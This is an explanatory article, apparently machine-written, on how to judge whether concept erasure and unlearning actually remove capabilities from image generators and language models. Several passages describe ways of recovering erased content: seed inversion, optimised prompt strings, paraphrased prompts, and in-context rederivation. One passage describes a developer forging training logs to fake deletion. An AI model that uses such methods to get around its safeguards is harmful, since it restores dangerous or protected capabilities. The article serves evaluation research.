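# Has a capability been removed if the model can still reconstruct an example of it?

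## Four meanings of "removed"

Developers can edit a trained AI model so that it no longer produces certain images or supplies certain knowledge, such as pictures of nudity, a particular painter's style, or facts that would help someone build a biological weapon. Researchers mostly call this concept erasure in image generators and unlearning in language models. They tend to say that the model has "forgotten" the concept or "lost" the capability. Those words have at least four meanings in the research literature, and a model that fits one meaning often doesn't fit another.

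Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an open image generator from 2022 that draws pictures from written requests. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) still treats it as a standard benchmark for erasure. *SalUn* (2023) introduced an editing method of the same name and applied it to this generator, with churches among the concepts to be erased. When the edited model was asked for an image of a church, an image classifier found one in about 0.4% of the results. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a rate of 73.8% for the unedited generator.

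Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024), ran a different test on a SalUn-edited version of the same generator. They took pictures of churches, searched for the starting noise from which the edited model would produce each one, and ran the model from that noise. They measured how closely the copies matched the originals, pixel by pixel, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, on which higher is closer. The copies averaged 28.74 dB, and the team counts 25 dB and above as high quality. A classifier found a church in 96% of the copies. The unedited generator scored 28.71 dB and 96%.

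Whether the edited generator has forgotten churches depends on the definition of forgetting. *Forget-Me-Not* (2023) defines it as separating the prompts for a concept from its visual content, and by that definition the edit worked almost perfectly. The edit failed by the definition of Rusanovsky and colleagues, which requires that the model can no longer produce any image of the concept with reasonable likelihood. The unedited model's matching score doesn't settle the question, because the edit may have left everything about churches in place, or a generator that had never seen a church might return the pictures just as well.

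### How the models work

A diffusion model learns to take noise out of images. During training, a program mixes random noise into a picture in a known amount, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture. A network called the encoder turns the picture into an array of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, the latent, and a decoder turns such an array back into a picture. If $z_0$ is the latent of a clean picture and $\epsilon$ is random noise, the noisy version at step $t$ is

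$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\alpha_t$ is a preset number that shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. By the last step almost nothing of the picture remains.

To draw something new, the generator runs this backwards. It starts from a seed, an array of random numbers in the shape of a latent. A text encoder converts the written request (the prompt) into numbers. The denoising network takes the current array, the step number and the encoded request, predicts the noise, and subtracts some of it. This repeats for perhaps 50 or 100 rounds, and then the decoder turns the result into a picture. The request affects every round, so the same seed gives different pictures for different requests. If the procedure is deterministic, the same seed and request always give the same picture, so it makes sense to search for the seed that produces a given picture.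 Researchers call this search inversion.

The model uses the picture encoder only when somebody supplies a picture, not when it draws from a text request. An editing method may also change only some of these components. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* retrains only the denoising network and leaves the encoder and decoder unchanged.

A language model can get a fact from its weights or from the prompt. The weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. The prompt includes the user's question, the conversation so far, and any document that the user pastes in or a search tool fetches. The model computes each next piece of text from both, and editing the weights does not change what is in the prompt. The model can also pick up a new definition or task from the prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context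 learning.

In either kind of model, an input passes through many layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called internal activations. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every input, activations vary with the input and hold the information the network has extracted from it so far. For an image classifier, the simplest case, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) writes the model as $f(x) = W\phi(x) + b$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations just before the final layer, and the final layer $(W, b)$ turns them into a score for each class. If only $W$ is changed, the classifier may never again answer "church", even though $\phi(x)$ is the same as before.

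Developers can try to produce a model without the target, meaning the concept, fact or skill that somebody wants gone, in two ways. Unlearning changes a trained model until it behaves as if it had not learned the target. Data filtering keeps material about the target out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered data. Their strictest filter removed the 8.42% of documents in the main training set that contained at least two terms from a blocklist built from biology papers. Filters make mistakes, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Still, a filtered model is the closest available approximation to a model that never learned the target.

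### The four definitions

The plainest meaning of "removed" is that the model fails at generation from scratch: it does not produce the target in response to an ordinary request. The tester supplies no example and no hint, and needs only the access that any customer has. For images the score is the detection rate, the share of outputs in which a classifier finds the target. For a language model the counterpart is a closed-book exam. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, write the condition as

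$$p_\theta(x \in X_{\text{target}} \mid c) = 0 \quad \text{for all } c \in C_{\text{target}}$$

In words, for every prompt $c$ in a chosen set, the model with weights $\theta$ has zero probability of producing an image $x$ that shows the target. The main weakness is that the condition doesn't cover prompts outside that set. It also doesn't cover a model whose weights have shifted slightly since the edit.

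Reconstruction from an example is a harder test for the edit to pass, because the tester supplies the very thing the model should be unable to make. In the version that Rusanovsky and colleagues use, the tester provides a picture with its caption and needs full access to the weights, because the search for a seed runs through the network. They check how close the copy is to the original and how likely the seed is, meaning how much it resembles the random noise from which the generator normally starts. A church that appears only from a very unlikely seed would be weak evidence of what the model tends to draw.

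A tester can also supply part of an example. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) gave edited models either a picture with a region masked out or an unfinished picture that the unedited model had stopped generating after 5 or 10 of its 50 steps. They then checked whether the target appeared when the edited model completed the picture.

For language models, the more pressing worry is in-context use or rederivation. Here "removed" means that the model cannot work with the target even when the prompt contains the missing material. The tester only needs to be able to write a prompt. The prompt may state the answer for the model to use, or it may give premises from which the model has to derive the answer.

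*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) explains rederivation with a toy example. A model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if unlearning deletes "tiger" perfectly, "big" and "striped" have to stay, or the model would lose zebras too. A user can then define a tiger in one sentence, perhaps under another name, and the model can reason about tigers again. A model that never trained on tigers can follow the same definition, and no unlearning method can do better here than never having trained on them. The text can also come from sources other than an attacker. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a model trained without a dangerous capability may still acquire it through online retrieval tools.

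A correct answer after a prompt of this kind may instead be cued recall, in which the text acts as a hint and brings out knowledge that was already in the weights. The model's output can look identical in both cases.

The last meaning concerns what is inside the model. A target has linear decodability if a linear probe, a classifier that does no more than take weighted sums of its inputs, can read it from the activations. The tester supplies labelled examples, runs them through the model, records the activations, and trains the probe to predict the labels. This takes access to the activations, though the model's own weights stay untouched. On this meaning "removed" says that the probe does no better than chance on new examples. It is a demand about telling churches from other things, and a network might do that well without being able to draw a church or say anything about one. (Relearning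 cost, the amount of further training that brings the target back, is a separate measurement that testers can make alongside any of the four.)

### Why they do not form a ladder

A model trained without the data doesn't pass all four tests, as the second and third rows below show, so the four meanings can't be ranked from weak to strong. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) gives a ranking of roughly this kind, with three levels: behavioural suppression, where the model only stops producing the target under standard prompts; attenuation, where traces in the internal representations grow weaker; and true forgetting, where the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the data. The third row uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Since a classifier doesn't produce images, naming the class stands in for generation from scratch.

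| Model and target | Passes | Fails | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn-edited image generator; churches | Generation from scratch: church in about 0.4% of images | Reconstruction: church in 96% of copies | *SalUn*; *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* |
| Language model trained on filtered data; biothreat-related knowledge | Generation from scratch: chance level on questions without answer options | In-context use: answers well with the relevant passage in the prompt | O'Brien and colleagues |
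| Classifier that never saw one CIFAR-10 class | Naming the class: 0% correct | Linear decodability: 77.35% correct by probe | Gao and colleagues |

The classifier in the last row had seen no training images of the class, but the features it learned from the other nine classes were enough for a probe to identify most images of the tenth. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the probe even did better on a model trained without one class than on the original model trained with it, scoring 85.2% on that class against 75.0%. The original model itself named the class correctly 74.4% of the time.

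A model can also fail only the test of generating from scratch. Rusanovsky and colleagues distinguish forgetting an image from forgetting a concept. A generator could lose the ability to return one particular picture of a church and still draw churches when prompted.

Even the ranking of editing methods changes with the test. Lu and colleagues compared two methods, STEREO and Task Vector, across ten objects and three art styles. On ordinary requests, STEREO did slightly better, with the target appearing in 0.0% of its images and 2.2% of Task Vector's. When the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited models finished the pictures, the order reversed, and the target appeared in 21.2% of STEREO's images and 6.1% of Task Vector's. The original model's steps may account for some of those appearances, but both methods started with the same kind of help.

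A model can pass the in-context test by becoming worse at using a certain kind of text, which is different from lacking the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues produced this result by adding circuit breaking to their filtered models. Circuit breaking is further training that scrambles the activations that harmful text normally produces. The combined models answered biothreat questions poorly even when the prompt contained the answer.

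### Capabilities and training data

All four meanings are about what a model can do or what it contains. Whether particular training data still affects the model is a separate question. People want to remove capabilities mainly for safety, and sometimes for copyright, because a weapon recipe or an imitation of a living artist does the same damage whichever documents the model learned it from. They want to remove the influence of data mainly for privacy, and sometimes for copyright, because a person or rights holder may be entitled to have specific records taken out even if the model's abilities hardly change.

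*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes removing the influence of data from removing a concept. Let $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})$ be the model that a training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ produces from data $\mathcal{D}$. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the examples that somebody has asked to delete, and $\mathcal{S}^{\text{full}}$ all the examples in the data that show the same concept or behaviour. Removing the influence of the data means producing a model indistinguishable from $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{S})$. Removing the concept means producing one indistinguishable from $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{S}^{\text{full}})$. Because two training runs on the same data end with slightly different weights, "indistinguishable" refers to the distribution of models that training could produce.

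The two goals coincide only when the request covers every example of the concept. In the paper's illustration, a model trains on various shapes and then has to delete two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still recognises the two deleted circles, because plenty of other circles remain in the data, but gets the deleted star wrong, because few other stars remain. Retraining fully deletes the requested data, but it fails if the goal was to stop the model from recognising circles.

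A test can also show no trace of training data that still influences the model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a developer that trains a model on mathematical reasoning data it had no right to use, then blocks the model from answering the questions in that dataset. A test on those questions shows nothing left, but if the examples made the model better at mathematics in general, and blocking the answers didn't undo that, they still influence the model. The relevant comparison is with a model retrained without the examples, which might be good at mathematics anyway.

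These two 2026 papers propose opposite restrictions on the word "unlearning". Yoon and colleagues would reserve it for deleting the influence of a specified set of data. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and would reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept. Most papers use the word for both, so a reader usually has to infer which is meant from the comparison model, if there is one.

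## State the claim and choose models to compare with

A tester can't check the claim "we have removed churches from this image generator" until the developer says what counts as a church, which inputs the claim covers, what access and how much help the tester gets, and what score would count as removal.

The target is usually the hardest part to define. Yoon and colleagues note that "forget Stephen King" could cover the author's life, the books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. If the target is the fact that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether the model may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with Spider-Man. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture and still leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes,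 but deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove far too much. The training data doesn't determine what the target includes, so the developer has to decide and publish the definition.

Access matters partly because the claim may be about the weights or about a finished product. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which takes the effect of certain training data out of the weights, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. A developer can suppress outputs by training the model further or by putting a filter around it. Suppression may leave the information in the weights, and anyone who downloads the weights gets them without the filter. Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either. A language model trained without a particular phone number may still produce it, because it has learned the format from other phone numbers.

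The score depends on how the tester gets the answer from the model. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, using the biology part of the WMDP benchmark, which has nearly 1,300 multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons. They put an optimised string of text before each question to bring back unlearned knowledge. The model got 53.9% right when they took its most probable letter (A, B, C or D) as its answer, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out.

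The claim about churches might look like this with the gaps filled in (the numbers are invented):

| Part of the claim | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Target | Any building that most people would recognise as a church, chapel or cathedral, inside or outside |
| Inputs | 500 published prompts, half naming a church and half only describing one |
| Access | The tester has the weights, with no filter around the model, and may not change them |
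| Help | Text only: no pictures, no half-finished images, no search for a seed |
| Score that counts as gone | A named classifier finds a church in at most 1 percentage point more of the images than it does for a never-trained model |

A tester could now disprove the claim if it is false, but the claim is also much narrower than the announcement. A generator could satisfy the claim and still produce a church from a seed that somebody had searched for, because the row on help explicitly excludes that case.

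The target in the last row is a score close to a never-trained model's, because zero can be the wrong goal. Yoon and colleagues note that a language model retrained without certain documents may still give partly correct answers about them. A model that refuses every question scores zero but doesn't behave like the retrained model.

### What each comparison model can show

The original model's score shows whether the test can detect the capability. If the original can't answer the questions or draw the target under the test's conditions, a low score for the edited model isn't evidence that the edit removed anything.

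A model never trained on the target shows what a competent model can do without having learned it. Such a model can still read a passage in the prompt, reason from related facts, and recognise shapes and textures learned from other pictures. If it does as well as the edited model, the test gives no evidence that the edited model retains any of the target.

A network with random weights has the same architecture as the edited model but has learned nothing, so any score it gets comes from the test procedure. If a search for a seed that reproduces a picture also succeeds on the random network, the search can fit the picture without anything the model learned, and success on the edited model is no evidence of memory. This control is less useful for written answers, because an untrained language model produces only gibberish.

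One never-trained model may not be enough, because training involves chance. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten image classifiers without one CIFAR-10 class, each from a different random start, and treated the spread among them as the normal range. They compared internal activations on six measures. To check the method, they also tested another never-trained classifier. It passed on five measures, but on the sixth it fell outside the range in about 18% of the resampled comparisons, which they counted as inconclusive. Six of the seven edited classifiers fell outside the range on every measure, and the seventh did so on four. With only one never-trained model, the team couldn't have told whether such differences were due to chance. They treat a result inside the range as "nothing detected", not proof of forgetting, since another measure might still find a difference.

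### Tests that supply their own answer

Many tests give the model a hint, an optimised prompt, a picture, or a little further training before measuring it. The test may then supply the information that it later finds in the model. Feng and colleagues show how easily this can happen.

One of their experiments used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. The team wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions from it. Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU existed, couldn't have known anything about these authors, so it served as the never-trained model. When the team trained it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, its accuracy on others rose significantly, although each question was supposed to concern separate facts. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess. If an edited model had improved in the same way, a tester might have concluded that the training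 had recovered hidden knowledge.

Prompts can also carry information. Łucki and colleagues had optimised a string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) on fewer than ten questions, and with that string in the prompt an edited model answered nearly 55% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Feng and colleagues compared how much the string could hold with how much it would need in order to dictate those answers. The model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and each question has four options, so

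$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}, \qquad 1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

The string is long enough to encode the answers. (It needs less information than the full set of answers, since guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right.) But the search used fewer than ten questions, so it had little chance of picking up the answers to the other 1,290 directly. It could have picked them up indirectly, because it also favors strings that move the edited model's activations towards those of the original model, which can answer the questions.

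In a second, more direct test, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted to the questions, then used seven of those questions to optimise a string on that copy. When they put the string in front of the questions and gave them to the ordinary model, without the extra training, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that the string carried knowledge across. It may have carried some, but the ordinary model already knew part of the biology, and the string could also have made it better at picking the right letter. Either way, accuracy rose by 14 points in a model that nobody had edited, so a similar rise in an edited model isn't good evidence that unlearning failed.

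The team proposes two principles. A test should add as little new information as possible to the model (minimal information injection), and it should match how people will use the model (downstream task awareness). They recommend that testers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the attack may add, and report results for several answer formats side by side. They admit that bits are a rough measure, because nobody knows how efficiently a language model uses them.

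They also suggest comparing the length of the target text with the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{tokens in the target text}}{\text{tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it}}$$

If a 5-token prompt makes a model produce a particular 50-token passage, most of the passage must have come from the model, because the prompt is too short to spell it out. A low ratio of passage length to prompt length doesn't show whether the model knows a fact, since it can know the fact without having memorised any passage about it.

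The problem is larger for pictures, because a search can adjust all 16,384 numbers in a Stable Diffusion seed to fit one image. In any of these cases, the tester can run the same procedure with the same budget on a never-trained model and see how much that model gains.

### Excess recovery

The three scores can go into one ratio:

$$\text{excess recovery} = \frac{\text{edited score} - \text{never-trained score}}{\text{original score} - \text{never-trained score}}$$

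Excess recovery is simple arithmetic, not a standard metric. A value of 0 means that the edited model does no better than one that never learned the target, and 1 means that it does as well as the original. Suppose that, with a hint in the prompt, the original answers 80% of questions correctly, the edited model 40% and the model that never learned the target 30%. Excess recovery is then (40 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.2. Dividing 40 by 80 would suggest that the edited model kept half of the original's ability, but 30 of its 40 points need no knowledge of the target.

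The ratio is only as good as the gap between the original and the never-trained model, as these invented scores show:

| Situation | Original | Never-trained | Edited | Excess recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | 80 | 30 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Narrow gap | 80 | 75 | 78 | 0.6, but unreliable |
| No gap | 80 | 80 | 80 | Undefined |
| Reversed gap | 70 | 80 | 75 | 0.5, but meaningless |
| Edited model below never-trained | 80 | 30 | 10 | −0.4 |

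An error of two points in the edited score moves the ratio by 0.4 with the narrow gap, but by only 0.04 with the wide gap. When there is no gap, the formula divides by zero, which is appropriate because the test doesn't distinguish a model that learned the target from one that didn't. With the reversed gap, the ratio is one half, as if half of the ability were left, even though the edited model scores worse than one that never had it. A reversed gap occurred on CIFAR-100, where the probe of Gao and colleagues did better on the never-trained classifier than on the original.

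A negative value with a wide gap means the edited model is doing worse than ignorance would explain. It may be refusing to answer, or the edit may have damaged it. Because of cases like these, a tester should always publish the three scores next to the ratio.

### Why retraining is the gold standard, and where it falls short

Researchers often call retraining from scratch without the target's data the gold standard. Bogen and colleagues explain why. Nobody can find a training example in the weights and delete it, as one would delete a row from a database. But data that never entered the training can't have shaped the weights. Triantafillou and colleagues use a formal definition of when an edited model counts as indistinguishable from a retrained one. Let $M_u$ be the edited model and $M_r$ the retrained one. For every set $R$ of possible models,

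$$\Pr[M_u \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_r \in R] + \delta$$

and the same has to hold with $M_u$ and $M_r$ swapped. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Retraining is expensive, so most evaluations use indirect measures instead. It is feasible for models of moderate size, since O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* therefore goes too far in describing retraining as computationally infeasible for modern language models, but few developers would repeat a frontier training run just to get a control.

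Even a model retrained without the target data may be able to produce the target, because it can infer it from other data. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. When Bogen and colleagues asked it for Mickey Mouse, it produced a recognisable one, which they trace to personal photographs from places like Disney World. They also argue that a model could work out the formulas of toxic molecules from an ordinary high-school chemistry curriculum. Whether a model trained on filtered data lacks the target therefore depends on what the filter removed. For very general abilities, there may be no sensible set of data to filter out. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of detecting edges in images, which a network could learn from almost any picture.

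The order of training stages can also affect whether an edited model matches one that never had the training. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the same four datasets, changing only the position of a safety dataset that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. They then unlearned that dataset with identical procedures. In a Llama model with about a billion weights, one common method cut the log-probability of refusals by 7.9 when the safety data had come first and by only 0.18 when they had come last. Leaving out the safety stage gives the same comparison model for all four positions, so four edited models that behave this differently can't all match it. The paper also proves, for a simple linear model, that such differences grow exponentially with the number of unlearning steps. These results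 cover methods that use only the data to be forgotten. The never-trained model can still serve as a comparison, but a method that matched it once may not do so on a model with another training history.

### Why the weights alone prove nothing

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, raise a more basic objection. Training changes the weights in many small steps, and each step uses the average over a small batch of examples:

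$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla L(w_t, x_i)$$

Here $w_t$ are the weights at step $t$, $\eta$ is the step size, $b$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $\nabla L(w_t, x_i)$ is the gradient, the direction of weight change that most increases the error on example $x_i$. The update depends on the batch only through the average gradient, so two batches with no examples in common can produce almost the same update.

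A dishonest developer can exploit this. When someone asks for a record to be deleted, the developer can find every step in the training log that used the record and look for a replacement batch without it that gives nearly the same step. The rewritten log describes a plausible training run that never used the record but ends in exactly the same weights. Those weights then count as both trained and not trained on the record. Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can establish unlearning from the weights or from a log of this kind. A developer can only show that it ran a suitable procedure, and needs outside auditors to confirm it.

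Later work has made the forgery look harder. An auditor can recompute each step and compare the result with the log. Even an honest log will show tiny errors, because different hardware adds numbers in a different order. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these errors and found that existing forgeries leave much larger ones, often by several orders of magnitude. An auditor who tolerates only hardware noise would catch these forgeries. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding an exact replacement made of valid training examples is computationally infeasible, though they haven't proved it. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that, under a mild assumption about the data, a randomly drawn example has a vanishingly small chance of working as a forgery unless somebody has engineered the data to allow it.

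These replies weaken the attack on training logs, but they don't answer the point about bare weights, since the auditor still needs the log. The objection matters most for claims about the influence of particular records. A tester can observe whether a generator draws churches on request, whichever pictures it was trained on. But anyone who relies on a comparison model supplied by the developer is trusting the developer's account of what that model was not trained on.

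### When nobody can afford to retrain

Yoon and colleagues accept several substitutes, as long as the tester says what each one does and doesn't approximate. If the target came in during a late stage of training, the developer can repeat only that stage without it. If the developer saved a copy of the model before the data came in, that copy also works. Otherwise, the developer can run the whole comparison on a smaller model.

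A small or early model may be a poor stand-in for a full-sized one. It is usually worse at reasoning from hints, so comparing with it makes the edited model appear to retain more of the capability than it does. Suppose the original scores 80, the edited model scores 65 and a full-sized never-trained model would score 60. Excess recovery is then 0.25. If the tester instead uses a small never-trained model that scores 40, excess recovery rises to 0.625. It is safer to train all the models in the comparison at the small size and then argue separately that the result carries over to the full size.

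Testers can also avoid the problem by inventing the target. The TOFU benchmark uses invented authors, whom no model has been trained on by accident, so a developer can teach a model about them, make it unlearn them, and compare the result with a copy that was never taught about them. TOFU includes a comparison of this kind, but Yoon and colleagues found several later papers that used its questions without the comparison. Results for invented authors may not carry over well to real knowledge, because a real subject such as virology is connected to much else the model has learned.

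If no substitute is available, the tester can still compare the edited model with the original and report how much the outputs changed. Yoon and colleagues would call that suppression or non-disclosure.

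## Ask for the target with no help

The most direct test of a removal claim is to ask the edited model for the target and count how often it appears. Edited models mostly do well on this test, at least when the request uses the same words as the edit, because of how the editing methods work. Three of these methods, from 2023 and 2024, are still common reference points.

### What the edits change

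ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needs only the name of the concept. It keeps a frozen copy of the original generator and trains a second copy. At each training step the frozen copy looks at a half-finished picture and predicts the noise twice, once for the request "church" and once for an empty request. The difference between the two predictions is what the word contributes. The second copy then learns to do the opposite when it gets that word:

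$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $c$ is the concept, $\theta^*$ are the frozen weights, and $\theta$ are the weights being trained. The word "church" would have no effect if $\eta$ were 0, and a larger $\eta$ makes it push the picture away from churches.

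The encoded prompt enters the denoising network through its cross-attention layers. One variant, ESD-x, trains only those layers, and the paper recommends it for erasing the styles of named artists. ESD-u trains the other layers and suits erasing nudity, which the model should not generate even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

UCE, which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, skips the training. Cross-attention multiplies each encoded word by matrices, and UCE replaces each such matrix $W^{\text{old}}$ with the $W$ that minimises

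$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \|W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|^2$$

The set $E$ holds the words to erase, each with a replacement $c_i^*$ ("art" for the name of the painter Kelly McKernan, say), and $P$ holds words whose effect should stay the same. This problem has an exact solution, so the edit takes less than a minute. With a single erased word $c_1$, the solution simplifies to

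$$W c = W^{\text{old}} c + (c_1^{\top} M^{-1} c)\; W^{\text{old}}(c_1^* - c_1), \qquad M = \sum_{E \cup P} c\,c^{\top}$$

So the edit shifts every input in the same direction, and the number in brackets sets how far. That number is close to 1 for the erased word if the word is distinct enough from the protected ones. A description that has little overlap with the erased word barely shifts, while a related word outside $P$ may shift part of the way. The edit does not change the layers that draw walls and steeples.

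For language models the corresponding method is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published in *The WMDP Benchmark* together with the WMDP questions. It works on the activations at a chosen layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|z_\theta^{\text{forget}} - k\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\|z_\theta^{\text{retain}} - z_{\theta^*}^{\text{retain}}\|^2$$

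The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards $k\,u$, where $u$ is a random direction and $k$ is a preset size, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text close to those of the original model. When someone then asks about a dangerous virus, the later layers receive much the same meaningless signal whatever the question, so the model answers incorrectly.

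Newer methods refine these ideas. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rotates the cross-attention matrices instead of adding to them, which preserves the angles between neurons, and can erase 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) extend erasure to flow-matching models, a newer type of image generator. For language models, *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) disturbs selected features, whereas RMU disturbs activations indiscriminately. ESD and UCE remain in use as baselines, for example in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026).

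### Which requests to try

Since these edits act on particular words or kinds of text, a tester should vary the wording. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) did this in *EMMA*, a benchmark of 206 concepts covering everyday objects, celebrities, art styles, unsafe content and brand logos. They asked for each concept by name and through descriptions that avoid the name, and for some concepts by synonym. One description of a dog begins "A loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". They had ChatGPT write the descriptions and checked that people understood them as intended. Each prompt produced 30 images.

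The table converts their scores for the 79 objects into detection rates. MACE, from 2024, is another method that edits cross-attention.

| Request | Original | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94.3% | 10.3% | 17.4% | 1.4% |
| Synonym or nickname | 59.1% | 17.9% | 19.9% | 9.5% |
| Short description | 70.7% | 32.4% | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Long description | 76.8% | 38.3% | 26.2% | 29.5% |

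MACE is nearly perfect when tested only with objects' names. When given long descriptions, however, it still produced the object in 29.5% of images, more than a third of the original model's rate, and ESD produced it at half the original's rate. UCE was the worst of the three methods on names but the best on long descriptions.

The original Stable Diffusion was poor at drawing celebrities from long descriptions. It produced the right face in only 7.5% of images, so MACE's 2.4% is weak evidence of thorough removal.

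A generator never trained on the target would also be a useful comparison, but EMMA doesn't include one. One of EMMA's prompts for the Converse logo describes black canvas high-tops with a star in a circle, and such a generator might draw something fairly close just by following that description.

*EraseBench* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap for synonyms and subtypes, such as "kitten" and "British shorthair" for a cat. The benchmark covers more than 100 concepts with over 1,000 prompts and ten images per prompt. Across ten objects, ESD's detection rate was 24.5% on the erased name and 50.5% on the alternatives. Receler, which adds small "eraser" layers and trains them against adversarial prompts, was the best of the five methods, with rates of 8.1% and 20.0%.

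UCE did much worse in this benchmark than in its own paper. Amara and colleagues still found the erased object in 41.8% of UCE's images when they prompted with the object's name, whereas Gandikota and colleagues had reported an average of 2.6% over ten objects. The two teams used different objects and classifiers, and probably different prompts. Each number may be right for its own test without holding for UCE in general.

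An edit to erase a general word may also miss specific things the word covers. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods. They combined 79 objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "small red wooden car", and generated four images for each. After an edit to erase "vehicle", requests for cars, buses and their variants still produced vehicles in 92% to 95% of images, depending on the method, compared with 96% before. In seven of the eleven categories they tried, every method left the rate above 80%. Adding a single adjective could be enough to get around an edit, and models that no longer drew "a bird" still drew a red bird. Erasing the variants one after another worked better than erasing them all at once, but someone has to identify the variants first.

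Searching over unusual text inputs also often brings erased concepts back. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this weakness.

### Counting hits

With thousands of images, a classifier usually decides which ones show the target, and it makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose it recognises a share $s$ of real churches and wrongly reports a church in a share $f$ of other images. If the true rate is $p$, the measured rate $d$ and the corrected estimate are

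$$d = p\,s + (1-p)\,f \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p = \frac{d-f}{s-f}$$

With $s = 80\%$ and $f = 1\%$, a measured rate of 2% means a true rate of about 1.3%, and a model that draws no churches would have a measured rate of 1% because of the classifier's false positives. If $s$ and $f$ are unknown, small differences between edited models' near-zero rates mean very little.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* reports results for ten objects, including cassette players, which scored low even before the edit. A classifier recognised them in only 15.6% of the original generator's images of them, compared with 99.6% for French horns. ESD lowered the figure for cassette players to 0.6%, but most of the shortfall from 100% was there before the edit. Stable Diffusion may draw cassette players badly, or the classifier may fail to recognise them, and the score alone doesn't show which.

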